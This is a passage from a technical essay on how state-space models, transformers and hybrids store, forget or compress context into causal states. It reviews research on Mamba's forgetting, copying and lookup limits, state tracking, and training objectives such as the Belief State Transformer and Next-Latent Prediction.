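where a is a learned positive number, and Δₜ and bₜ depend on the token. When Δₜ is close to zero, the state hardly changes and the token leaves almost no trace. When Δₜ is large, the new token replaces most of what was there. With a = 1, a Δₜ of 0.001 keeps 99.9% of the old value and a Δₜ of 5 keeps 0.7%.

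Gu and Dao present this selection as a way to compress context, and contrast it with attention, which "explicitly does not compress context at all". They want a state that is small but contains all the necessary information, which is close to the definition of a minimal sufficient statistic. The mechanism lets a model forget, but forgetting harmless information still doesn't lower the log loss.

### When old information does harm

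In a state-space model, however, useless information is often harmful. Bondaschi, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025), in *From Markov to Laplace*, trained small Mamba models on sequences of 0s and 1s in which the current token sets the odds for the next one. Each sequence had its own randomly chosen odds, so the model had to estimate them from the context. If all odds are equally likely in advance, the best estimate that token j comes next is

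(nⱼ + 1)/(n + 2),

where n is the number of times the current token has occurred earlier in the sequence and nⱼ is the number of times j followed it. If 0 has occurred four times before and a 1 followed it three times, the next 0 should be followed by a 1 with probability 4/6.

The causal state consists of the current token and the counts of each kind of transition. A single-layer Mamba model closely matched the best estimate. To see how, Bondaschi and colleagues studied a simplified version in which each update depends on the last two tokens. After training, it multiplied the old state by a factor close to 1 at every step, so the state was nearly a sum with one term per transition.

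A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. The histories 00101 and 01001 start with the same token and contain the same transitions, so with a factor of exactly 1 they would lead to the same state. Here the form of the update makes the model merge equivalent histories, without any pressure from the loss to save memory.

Bondaschi and colleagues then added a third token, which appeared with a probability of 1% at each step. After it, the sequence continued with new odds, so the old counts were no longer useful. The trained Mamba erased them by setting the factor close to 0 at this token and close to 1 everywhere else.

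The loss explains why the model clears its old counts after the switch. Suppose that a 1 had followed 0 in 90 of 100 cases before the switch. The correct estimate afterward is 1/2, but a model that kept adding to the old counts would estimate 91/102, or about 0.89. New counts go into the same places as old ones, so the model has to clear the old ones to predict well. A transformer can leave old tokens in its cache and give them no weight. In the informal experiment with defunct coin flips, old flips did no harm in the residual stream, and the transformers kept them.

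### When the causal state is the whole text

For some tasks, no summary can be much smaller than the text. In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) consider a model that reads a random string of L tokens from an alphabet of size D, then a marker, and must repeat the string. Each of the Dᴸ possible strings requires a different continuation after the marker, so each has its own causal state.

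A model with a fixed-size state produces its copy from that state alone. If the state can take S values, the model can produce at most S different copies, so it correctly copies at most a fraction S/Dᴸ of the strings of length L over an alphabet of D letters. To succeed at least half the time, the model needs a state of at least L log₂ D − 1 bits. For 300 random letters from an alphabet of 26, that is about 1,409 bits.

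This limit is too loose to explain the experimental results of Jelassi and colleagues. A state of only 1,000 32-bit numbers could hold more than 20 strings of 300 letters. Yet when they trained models to copy strings of up to 300 letters, transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as Mamba, and an LSTM didn't learn the task. When they trained models on strings of up to 50 letters and tested them on longer ones, the accuracy of Mamba and the LSTM fell to zero almost immediately beyond the training length, while a transformer with a suitable position encoding was almost perfect up to 1,000 letters. The transformer found its place by searching for an earlier match to roughly the last five letters, so it didn't have to summarize the string.

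Another of their experiments changed the size of the causal state while keeping the text nearly the same. The model had to find a short sequence, the key, in a list and output the tokens after it. If the key comes after the list, the model must store the whole list, because any part of it might be needed. If the key comes before the list, the model only has to store the key and, once it finds a match, the tokens that follow. After training on lists of up to 30 tokens, the fixed-state models did poorly on longer lists when the key came after the list, but when it came before, they solved them perfectly and outperformed some of the transformers.

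Pretrained Mamba models showed the same weakness. Given a phone book with at least 70 entries and then a name, a transformer with 410 million parameters found the number more often than a Mamba model with 2.8 billion. But the Mamba models were slightly better than transformers of the same size at predicting ordinary text. These are small models from 2023, but the capacity limit applies to any fixed-size state.

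Writing out intermediate steps doesn't remove this limit. Wen, Dang and Lyu (2025), in *RNNs Are Not Transformers (Yet)*, prove that a recurrent model whose memory grows more slowly than the length of the text can't reliably look up items in long texts, however much it writes before answering. In the proof, one person runs the model on the text and sends its state to another, who then asks a question. If the second person could always get the right answer, the state would have to contain the answers to all possible questions, but it is too small. Reasoning written after the question doesn't help, because the model only has the same state to work from.

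The minimal summary can also become large even when the task involves no copying. In the task of Bondaschi and colleagues, if the odds depend on the last k tokens, there are 2ᵏ contexts to keep counts for. They prove that any recurrent model whose estimates are always within ε of the best ones needs at least 2ᵏ(1 − 3ε) log(1/ε) bits of state. For k = 10 and ε = 0.01, this is about 6,600 bits, and it doubles each time k increases by one. The best known transformer construction needs three layers and a width that grows only in proportion to k, because it can count the relevant cases in its cache as needed.

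### Small causal states that a linear update can't track

A model can also have enough memory to store the causal state but be unable to compute it. Suppose a text describes a series of rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 possible orders, so storing the current one takes less than 7 bits. But Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, prove that Mamba can't track the order over texts of unlimited length.

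The obstacle is the matrix that multiplies the old state. In Mamba this matrix is diagonal, so each coordinate has its own factor, and a series of updates multiplies the coordinate by a product of ordinary numbers. Fixed-depth circuits can compute such products for text of any length. Merrill and colleagues show that the whole model therefore belongs to the complexity class TC⁰, which also contains everything transformers can compute in a single pass. Tracking rearrangements of five objects is outside this class if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, as is widely conjectured. The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers and a precision that grows only with the logarithm of the text's length.

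A full matrix that depends on the current token removes the obstacle and lets one layer track any finite automaton. The layer's state can be a vector with a 1 in the position for the automaton's current state and zeros elsewhere. Each token's matrix then moves the 1 to the position for the next state. For the Even Process, the matrix for the token 1 swaps the two coordinates.

Merrill and colleagues tested this on three tasks in which the state has 60 possible values. They looked for the fewest layers that gave more than 90% accuracy at each sequence length. An ordinary recurrent network and a state-space model with full matrices needed one layer at every length tested. Transformers, Mamba and an older state-space model needed more layers for longer sequences on the two tasks where the order of the updates matters. One of these two tasks lies within TC⁰, so the theorem doesn't explain why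 the models needed more layers for it. The models may be weaker than the theorem allows, or training may fail to find the solution.

Full matrices require more computation, and in 2024 Merrill and colleagues left open whether they would be practical in large language models. The dense state-space model from the previous section, which learned modular addition from a handful of examples, uses full matrices. In 2026 Mozer and colleagues still described the most popular form of recurrence as unable to track state, and listed better state-space models among their research directions.

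A restricted update can also make the state finer than necessary. Mamba multiplies each coordinate of its state by a factor between 0 and 1, so the same update can bring two values of a coordinate closer together but can't reverse their order. On the Even Process, each 1 must swap states A and B, but such an update can't keep swapping two values during a long run of 1s. A single layer can instead store the length of the run, by adding 1 for each 1 and resetting the total at each 0. Later layers then have to work out whether the length is even. The run length has 2 bits more entropy than the causal state, and this redundancy comes from the restriction on the update.

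### States too large to need forgetting

A state-space model should have to discard information once its fixed-size state is full. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Stuffed Mamba* that models often don't discard information during training, because the state is too large for the training texts to fill.

The released Mamba-2 models tested were trained on texts of 8,000 tokens. Within that length, all but the smallest model almost always found a five-digit number in a long text. In texts of more than 16,000 tokens, the models did poorly or failed completely, even when the number was close to the end. Forgetting old tokens doesn't explain those failures, because a model that forgot only old tokens would still have remembered a number near the end.

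Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to interference. Mamba-2 stores a value under a key by adding their product to the state. When the model reads the state with one token's key, it gets that token's value plus a contribution from every other token, in proportion to the overlap between the two keys and to how much of that other token remains in the state. Each head in the released models has keys with 128 coordinates, so at most 128 keys can have no overlap with one another. With more tokens, the unwanted contributions add up, and the model has to fade old tokens to keep recent ones readable.

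The models had hardly learned to forget. In one layer, three of the eight heads examined retained more than 99.7% of the first token's strength after 8,000 tokens. Chen and colleagues then made the model forget, without further training, by multiplying the decay factor by 0.9999 at every step and weakening each new entry by a quarter. At that rate, a token 32,000 places back keeps at most 4% of its strength. The change lowered the loss on long texts but raised it somewhat on short ones.

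More training made the problem worse. A model trained from scratch on sequences of 512 tokens could at first handle longer texts, because it retained recent tokens and forgot earlier ones. As training lowered the loss, the model learned to retain more, and its recall improved within 512 tokens but worsened beyond that.

To find out when models do learn to forget, Chen and colleagues trained six sizes of Mamba-2 on texts of up to 256,000 tokens. Each state size had a threshold, which followed a straight line almost exactly:

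T = 5.172N − 4.469,

where T is the training length in thousands of tokens and N is the number of values in the state, in millions. A model with 370 million parameters has a state of about 13 million values, so it learns to forget only if the training texts are longer than roughly 60,000 tokens.

The slope of the line is 193 state values per token. At 16 bits each, those values take up about 3,100 bits, while a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes fewer than 17 bits to store. The pressure to forget therefore begins long before the state reaches its nominal capacity, but only at contexts far longer than those these models are typically trained on.

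This pressure may make a model forget useful information along with information it no longer needs. Chen and colleagues counted a model as having learned to forget if its loss stayed under control on texts of a million tokens, so their test doesn't show what the model forgot. In Mamba-2, one decay factor multiplies everything a head has stored, so a head can't erase a useless item without also fading the useful ones. Some selectivity is still possible, because a model can avoid storing an item or keep different items in different heads. After further training, the model with 370 million parameters found the five-digit number almost perfectly in texts of 256,000 tokens, about four times its threshold. But the filler was repetitive, so the state had little else to hold.

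In *Quantifying Memory Utilization with Effective State-Size*, Parnichkun, Tumma and colleagues (2025) propose a measure of how much of its available memory a model uses. The measure draws on control theory and applies to both attention and recurrence. They found that language models with different architectures respond differently to tokens that mark the end of a passage, where one would expect a model to drop details it no longer needs. Using less memory doesn't mean a model is closer to the causal states, since it could use a small part of its state to store useless facts, or a large part because the source requires it.

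### Which architectures treat equivalent histories alike?

If recurrence encourages a model to find the true state, recurrent models should carry over more of what they learn from one history to an equivalent one. Vafa and colleagues compared five architectures on the walker with five positions and on Othello. As before, one score measures whether a fine-tuned model gives histories with the same state the same label. The other measures whether it tells histories with different states apart. Each cell shows the score without next-token training and then with it:

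| Model | Walker, same state | Walker, different states | Othello, same state | Othello, different states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 0.35 → 0.57 | 0.75 → 0.80 | 0.23 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.46 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.92 | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 |
| Mamba | 0.26 → 0.57 | 0.77 → 0.87 | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.24 → 0.62 | 0.79 → 0.86 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.69 |
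| Transformer | 0.27 → 0.48 | 0.74 → 0.68 | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 |

On the walker, the transformer ended with the lowest scores of the five models and was the only one that became worse at telling different positions apart. It also did worse than the others when Vafa and colleagues varied the number of positions. The walker's position is its starting point plus the moves to the right minus the moves to the left. A transformer can compute that as easily as the count difference for two coins, so the gap must come from the solution it learns in training rather than from what the architecture can represent.

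Recurrent models lose their advantage on Othello, where the transformer scores highest for treating equal boards alike, though it had that score before it saw any games. Next-token training raised this score for all four recurrent models but made every model worse at telling different boards apart. A model can produce both changes by giving almost everything the same label, so the gains on Othello partly reflect models treating different boards as the same. Two small worlds are not enough to rank the architectures, and the scores measure how models generalize after fine-tuning, not what their states contain.

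### What attention changes in a hybrid

A recurrent state must refine the causal states only if the model predicts from that state alone. In a hybrid, the attention layers also have a cache, so perfect prediction requires only that the state and the cache together contain enough information. The recurrent state can therefore be coarser than the causal states. In the lookup task with the key last, for instance, the recurrent state could contain nothing about the list, and the attention layers could search for the key in the cache.

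Wen and colleagues prove that a linear recurrent model of fixed size with one attention layer at the end can solve the lookup tasks that are impossible with a fixed-size state alone. If it can also write out intermediate steps, it can carry out any computation that takes polynomial time. They tested models on deciding whether a graph is a tree from a list of its edges, a task where the need for lookup is less obvious. When models wrote out their reasoning, Mamba's accuracy fell sharply as graphs grew from 16 to 64 nodes, but Mamba with one added attention layer did about as well as a transformer.

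Wen and colleagues also compared three language models of about 1.3 billion parameters: a transformer, a Mamba model and a hybrid with four attention layers. The last two were trained to imitate the transformer. The test used 350 questions that each required two Wikipedia paragraphs, and all three models answered them correctly when they saw only those paragraphs. The researchers then added as many as six other paragraphs. When the paragraphs were in random order, the Mamba model lost the most accuracy, and the hybrid did much better. When the two relevant paragraphs came just before the question, all three models remained accurate.

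The contrast indicates that the Mamba model kept recent paragraphs in a more usable form than older ones. The question comes at the end, so the model has no information about which paragraphs will matter as it reads them. Favoring recent paragraphs is a sensible default, but how recent a paragraph is has nothing to do with whether its content is still needed.

Large hybrids also use few attention layers. Goomba Lab reported in 2025 that dozens of research groups had found the best ratio to be about 3 to 10 state-space layers for each attention layer, based on next-token prediction quality alone and not on savings in computation. At these ratios, the cache is between a quarter and an eleventh the size of the cache in a transformer with the same width and number of layers. The lab compares attention to a database that stores every observation, and the recurrent state to a brain with a limited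 but continuous memory.

Recurrent layers may do more than store information more efficiently. When Goomba Lab trained models on single characters instead of the usual multi-character tokens, Mamba predicted better than a transformer that saw the same data and used twice the computation. With ordinary tokens, the two would perform about equally well. Goomba Lab concludes that attention works best on data already condensed into meaningful units. On that view, the recurrent layers in a hybrid could condense the data while the attention layers look up information in it.

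These results fit a division of labour between attention and the recurrent state, but they measure predictions and answers, not what the state contains. The log loss doesn't penalize a hybrid for storing the same detail twice, and Chen and colleagues' results suggest that a large state keeps old tokens until they interfere with newer ones. One could test for a division of labour by training a hybrid and a pure state-space model on the same texts, then measuring how much of a distant passage a decoder can recover from each recurrent state. If attention lets the recurrent state store less detail, the decoder should recover less from the hybrid's state.

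## What happens when a transformer is trained to compress?

Ordinary training does not penalize a transformer for how much it remembers, but developers can add terms to the loss that act on its vectors. Two methods from Microsoft Research, the Belief State Transformer and Next-Latent Prediction (NextLat), do this for the final vector. Under next-token training alone, that vector can omit anything that only later tokens depend on. The papers on both methods call the resulting vector "compact", but their theorems prove a different property, that the vector is sufficient to predict the whole future.

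### Predicting from both ends

Hu and colleagues built the Belief State Transformer from two encoders. A forward encoder F turns a prefix x₁ … xₜ into a vector, and a backward encoder B does the same for a suffix xₜ₊ₖ … xₙ, where n is the length of the text. Two output heads receive both vectors. One head, p, predicts the token just after the prefix, and the other, q, predicts the token just before the suffix. The loss for one such pair is

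−log p(xₜ₊₁ | F, B) − log q(xₜ₊ₖ₋₁ | F, B).

Training averages this over prefixes and suffixes, either of which may be empty, with at least one token missing between them. To generate text, the model needs only the forward encoder and a stored vector for the empty suffix.

The theorem says that if both heads give the correct probabilities for every prefix and suffix, the forward vector is sufficient for the whole future. The proof generates the future in reverse:

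1. Give the previous-token head the forward vector and an empty suffix. It returns the distribution of the last token, xₙ.
2. Draw that token and encode it with B. The head now returns the distribution of xₙ₋₁ given the prefix and xₙ.
3. Repeat until only the prefix remains. By the chain rule, this samples whole continuations with the correct probabilities.

The forward vector is the only source of information about the prefix in these steps, so it must contain everything relevant. The proof does not use the next-token head.

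For the source that produces ACA or BCB, the previous-token head, given an empty suffix, must predict a final A after the prefix A and a final B after the prefix B. The two prefixes therefore need different vectors. Ordinary training doesn't require this, because C follows both prefixes.

Hu and colleagues tested path-finding on star graphs, in which several arms lead out from one node. The model reads a list of edges, a start and a goal, then writes the path. Their standard transformer did no better than chance, while the Belief State Transformer solved all three kinds of graph tested. Removing either the backward encoder or the previous-token head reduced its performance to chance.

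After the prompt, prediction depends only on the correct path, so the edges of the other arms and the order of the list no longer matter. Yet probes recovered more of the graph description from the Belief State Transformer than from the standard model. Some of that extra information may concern the correct path, which is part of the description, but Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the full description is more than a vector must contain to be sufficient. The result does not support the idea that the objective removes useless detail.

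The number of prefix–suffix pairs grows with the square of the text's length, so training takes a lot of compute. On children's stories, the original version trained at about a fifteenth of the standard model's speed and had a higher next-token loss, 1.013 against 0.929. A revised version with a shared encoder, 2% of the pairs and more weight on the next token reached a loss of 0.926 at about a quarter of the standard model's speed.

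### Predicting the next vector

NextLat needs only one transformer and a small additional network, g. Let hₜ be the transformer's final vector at position t. The network receives this vector and the next token, and predicts the next final vector:

ĥₜ₊₁ = hₜ + g(hₜ, xₜ₊₁).

*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* gives the loss as

L = L_token + λ₁L_vector + λ₂L_KL.

L_token is the ordinary log loss. L_vector measures the distance between ĥₜ₊₁ and hₜ₊₁, using a function that is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. L_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the next-token distributions that the output layer computes from hₜ₊₁ and from ĥₜ₊₁. Training can also apply g several times, feeding it its own predictions, and average the losses over the steps. After training, developers can discard g and run the transformer as usual.

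The theorem assumes that the output layer gives the correct next-token probabilities from hₜ and that g predicts the next vector exactly. Although both conditions concern only one step, together they make hₜ sufficient for the whole future, by an induction like the one for recurrent states.

Hu and colleagues' perfect next-token predictor meets the first condition but not the second. Its vector is the same after A as after B, so when C arrives, g outputs the same prediction in both cases, even though the targets differ. Giving A and B different vectors removes the error.

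The condition on g is not enough by itself. Hong points out that if the vector is constant, the next vector is perfectly predictable, but the model can predict tokens only from their overall frequencies.

### A complete record also passes

On the Even Process, NextLat's two conditions hold for the causal state, the length of the current run of 1s, and the full history, because each predicts perfectly and has a recursive update.

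Even a very simple g can keep a complete record if it has unlimited precision. It could use the linear rule that adds each coin toss as another digit of one number. With limited precision, g could instead keep a window of recent tokens and shift it by one place at each step, but it would lose the oldest tokens whether or not they still mattered.

The condition on g does rule out redundant vectors that have no recursive update, such as one that holds the parity of the current run and the token five positions back. The model could meet the condition by dropping the old token or by also carrying the four tokens in between.

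The gradient of L_vector points more directly towards carrying them. Training treats the target hₜ₊₁ as fixed, so this gradient can change hₜ to make hₜ₊₁ easier to predict, but it can't simplify hₜ₊₁ itself. The indirect effects are harder to work out because every position uses the same weights.

Any compression must therefore come from the limited size of the vector, the limits of g, or the course of optimization. The NextLat paper describes the width of g as an effective bottleneck. But in all its experiments, the hidden layers of g were at least as wide as the transformer's vector, and four times as wide in the taxi experiment. The formula for ĥₜ₊₁ also adds hₜ unchanged, so g doesn't need to do anything to preserve a detail that stays in the same coordinates.

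The paper warns that if g could attend to all earlier vectors, the pressure to compress would disappear. For larger models, it proposes letting g attend to only the last few.

A model given space for a summary won't necessarily use it as one. *AGI Maze Prediction Datasets* (2026) describes a transformer that was given extra memory cells, but no loss that forced them to hold the state of a maze. On one type of maze, it predicted positions with 0.886 accuracy, compared with 0.951 for the ordinary transformer.

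### Taxi routes again

The NextLat paper used Vafa and colleagues' random taxi walks to compare four training objectives. Its transformers had 48 layers and trained for six passes over the data, compared with one in the original study. All four models always predicted a legal next turn on ordinary test routes.

| Training objective | Agreement between routes to the same place | Effective rank of the vectors | Valid routes despite detours |
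|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 0.65 | 160.1 | 85% |
| Several tokens, predicted separately | 0.64 | 57.7 | 95% |
| Several tokens, predicted jointly | 0.32 | 215.8 | 87% |
| NextLat | 0.71 | 52.7 | 95% |

In the detour test, the researchers replaced the model's chosen turn with a random legal one 75% of the time. NextLat cut the share of invalid routes from 15% to 5%. It had a smaller effect on equivalent routes, where failures fell from 35% of pairs to 29%. The paper gives one score per model, so it is unclear how much these figures would vary between training runs.

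Effective rank measures how many directions the vectors use. The researchers collected the final vectors in a matrix, divided its singular values by their sum to get shares pᵢ, and calculated exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ). Fifty equally strong directions give an effective rank of 50. Vectors with a low effective rank can still distinguish every history, just as a two-dimensional map gives every intersection in Manhattan its own point.

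Multi-token prediction, which predicts several tokens separately, reduced the rank almost as much as NextLat did and gave the same detour score, but it left the agreement between equivalent routes unchanged. The comparison of ranks is uneven because, for the multi-token model, the researchers measured the output of the part that predicts the next token, rather than the shared vector that all its predictions start from. The shared vector may have a higher rank.

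Many recent language models may already get some of these benefits because they are trained with multi-token prediction. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (Teoh, 2026) lists DeepSeek-V3, GLM-5, Kimi K3 and Nemotron 3 among them. Teoh, who is also the first author of the NextLat paper, shows that the standard multi-token gradient contains a term that pulls each early prediction towards the model's own later next-token prediction. This term provides much the same signal as NextLat's L_KL.

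### Puzzles that require planning

NextLat produced larger gains on Countdown, where the model must combine four numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. A standard transformer solved 33.1% of new problems and the Belief State Transformer 42.3%. The other methods depended on how far ahead they predicted during training:

| Training objective | 1 step | 4 steps | 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several tokens, predicted separately | 39.2% | 49.7% | 57.3% |
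| Several tokens, predicted jointly | 39.0% | 49.4% | 55.0% |
| NextLat | 54.8% | 57.6% | 58.7% |

NextLat's advantage over separate token prediction was 15.6 percentage points with one step but only 1.4 with eight. Most of its one-step gain came from predicting the vector. The model solved 50.7% of the problems with L_vector alone and 38.2% with L_KL alone.

On path-star graphs, the same kind of puzzle as Hu and colleagues' star graphs, NextLat came close to 100% on all three shapes tested. The Belief State Transformer began to fail on the largest, which had seven arms. Each model trained on a fixed set of 200,000 graphs, whereas Hu and colleagues used 8 million.

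These gains probably have little to do with discarding the past. Both puzzles require the model to plan several steps before it writes the first one, so the vector needs to contain more about the future. NextLat also helped Mamba solve path-star graphs, even though Mamba already compresses the past into a fixed-size state. Linear probes on children's stories predicted tokens up to 20 places ahead more accurately from NextLat's vectors than from a standard transformer's.

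In another experiment, the researchers trained a two-layer transformer with NextLat to track rearrangements of five objects over 12 steps. The transformer failed on sequences of 36 steps. But when they took its vector after the first token and let g do all the later updates alone, g was more than 95% accurate at that length. It had learned a rule it could apply recursively, even though it was trained only on single updates within short sequences.

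### Ordinary language

The benefits were much smaller for language models with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. Perplexity, the exponential of the average log loss, rose from 10.52 with standard training to 10.83 with one-step NextLat, which means the log loss rose by about 0.03 nats per token. Average accuracy on eight benchmarks went from 58.82% to 58.79%. The two-step version had a perplexity of 10.88 and an accuracy of 59.21%.

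The clearest practical gain was that text generation became up to 3.3 times faster, because the small network g can draft several tokens in a row for the transformer to check in parallel. When g was trained on two steps, the transformer accepted an average of 4.59 of its drafted tokens at a time on Wikipedia text, so g's predictions remained useful well beyond those two steps.

Other researchers have started to use the loss. *Multimodal Latent Reasoning via Predictive Embeddings* (2026) adds it because a model's final vector may not reliably summarize the preceding context.

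*Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil, 2026) describes a September entry to BabyLM, a competition for models trained on small amounts of text. The models combined one-step NextLat with a modified form of attention. In an ablation on 10 million words, NextLat raised the modified models' score on a grammar test by 0.83 percentage points, but its effect was not significant in the paper's statistical analysis. In a standard transformer, NextLat lowered the score from 68.16% to 67.68%. The change in attention had a larger effect, about 2.5 points.

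NextLat had a clearer effect on how well the models' predictions matched human reading behaviour, such as eye movements and reading times (t = 5.22). It also improved scores on five of seven language-understanding tasks after fine-tuning, but the models compared also differed in their output layers and numbers of parameters. Brasoveanu and colleagues chose NextLat partly because people must condense language quickly, before their memory of the exact words fades. They did not measure whether the models merged equivalent histories.

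### What a smaller memory gives up

*Pretraining Recurrent Networks without Recurrence* imposes a stricter limit. A transformer encodes the past into a fixed-size memory, and a separate decoder must predict the future without access to the earlier tokens. A recurrent network then learns to update that memory one token at a time.

To see what the memories contained, the researchers trained small models whose memory had only two dimensions. In a retrieval task, where the model had to remember one item in a long sequence, many histories mapped to a few points: one for the start, one for the moment before the item, and one for each value of the item. In a copying task, where every detail mattered, the memories formed a tree with different strings in separate places. The loss doesn't penalize redundant detail, and the copying result suggests that two dimensions could hold many distinctions, so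 lack of space is unlikely to be the only reason the retrieval model merged histories.

On children's stories, the researchers needed more training compute to reach the same loss with less memory. The method also failed to solve a task that required storing key-value pairs and returning the value for a given key.

Such lookups are also a problem for NextLat. When a prompt gives a phone book and then asks for one person's number, a standard transformer can leave the entries in its cache until it reads the name. NextLat's conditions require the final vector to contain every entry before the name appears. If the entries don't fit, the two parts of the loss conflict, because fetching the number from the cache improves the token prediction but makes the new vector harder for g to predict.

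The NextLat experiments did not test this, because the language models were trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens and the reported benchmarks do not measure recall from long documents. The small rise in perplexity could reflect a conflict of this kind or just the effect of training on an additional objective.

Minimal summaries also depend on which questions the training data contains. *Pretraining Recurrent Networks without Recurrence* describes an ideal memory that keeps the personalities of a story's characters but drops what they wore on a particular day. That memory is no use for answering a question about the clothes. In the coin example, the count difference predicts every later toss perfectly, but it doesn't show whether the second toss was an A. If such questions never appear in training, a minimal summary need not keep the information required to answer them.

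Compression is most useful when the future depends on a few well-defined variables, such as a position on a map or the order of five objects. A model that treats equivalent histories alike can apply what it learns from one to the others, so it needs fewer examples. An exact record is more useful for an assistant that must answer open-ended questions about a document, because almost any sentence could matter later.

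NextLat doesn't force a choice between the two, because it leaves the key-value cache in place. Even if the final vector doesn't encode what a character is wearing, later positions can still attend to the sentence that described it. For the same reason, NextLat doesn't reduce the memory needed to store the cache.
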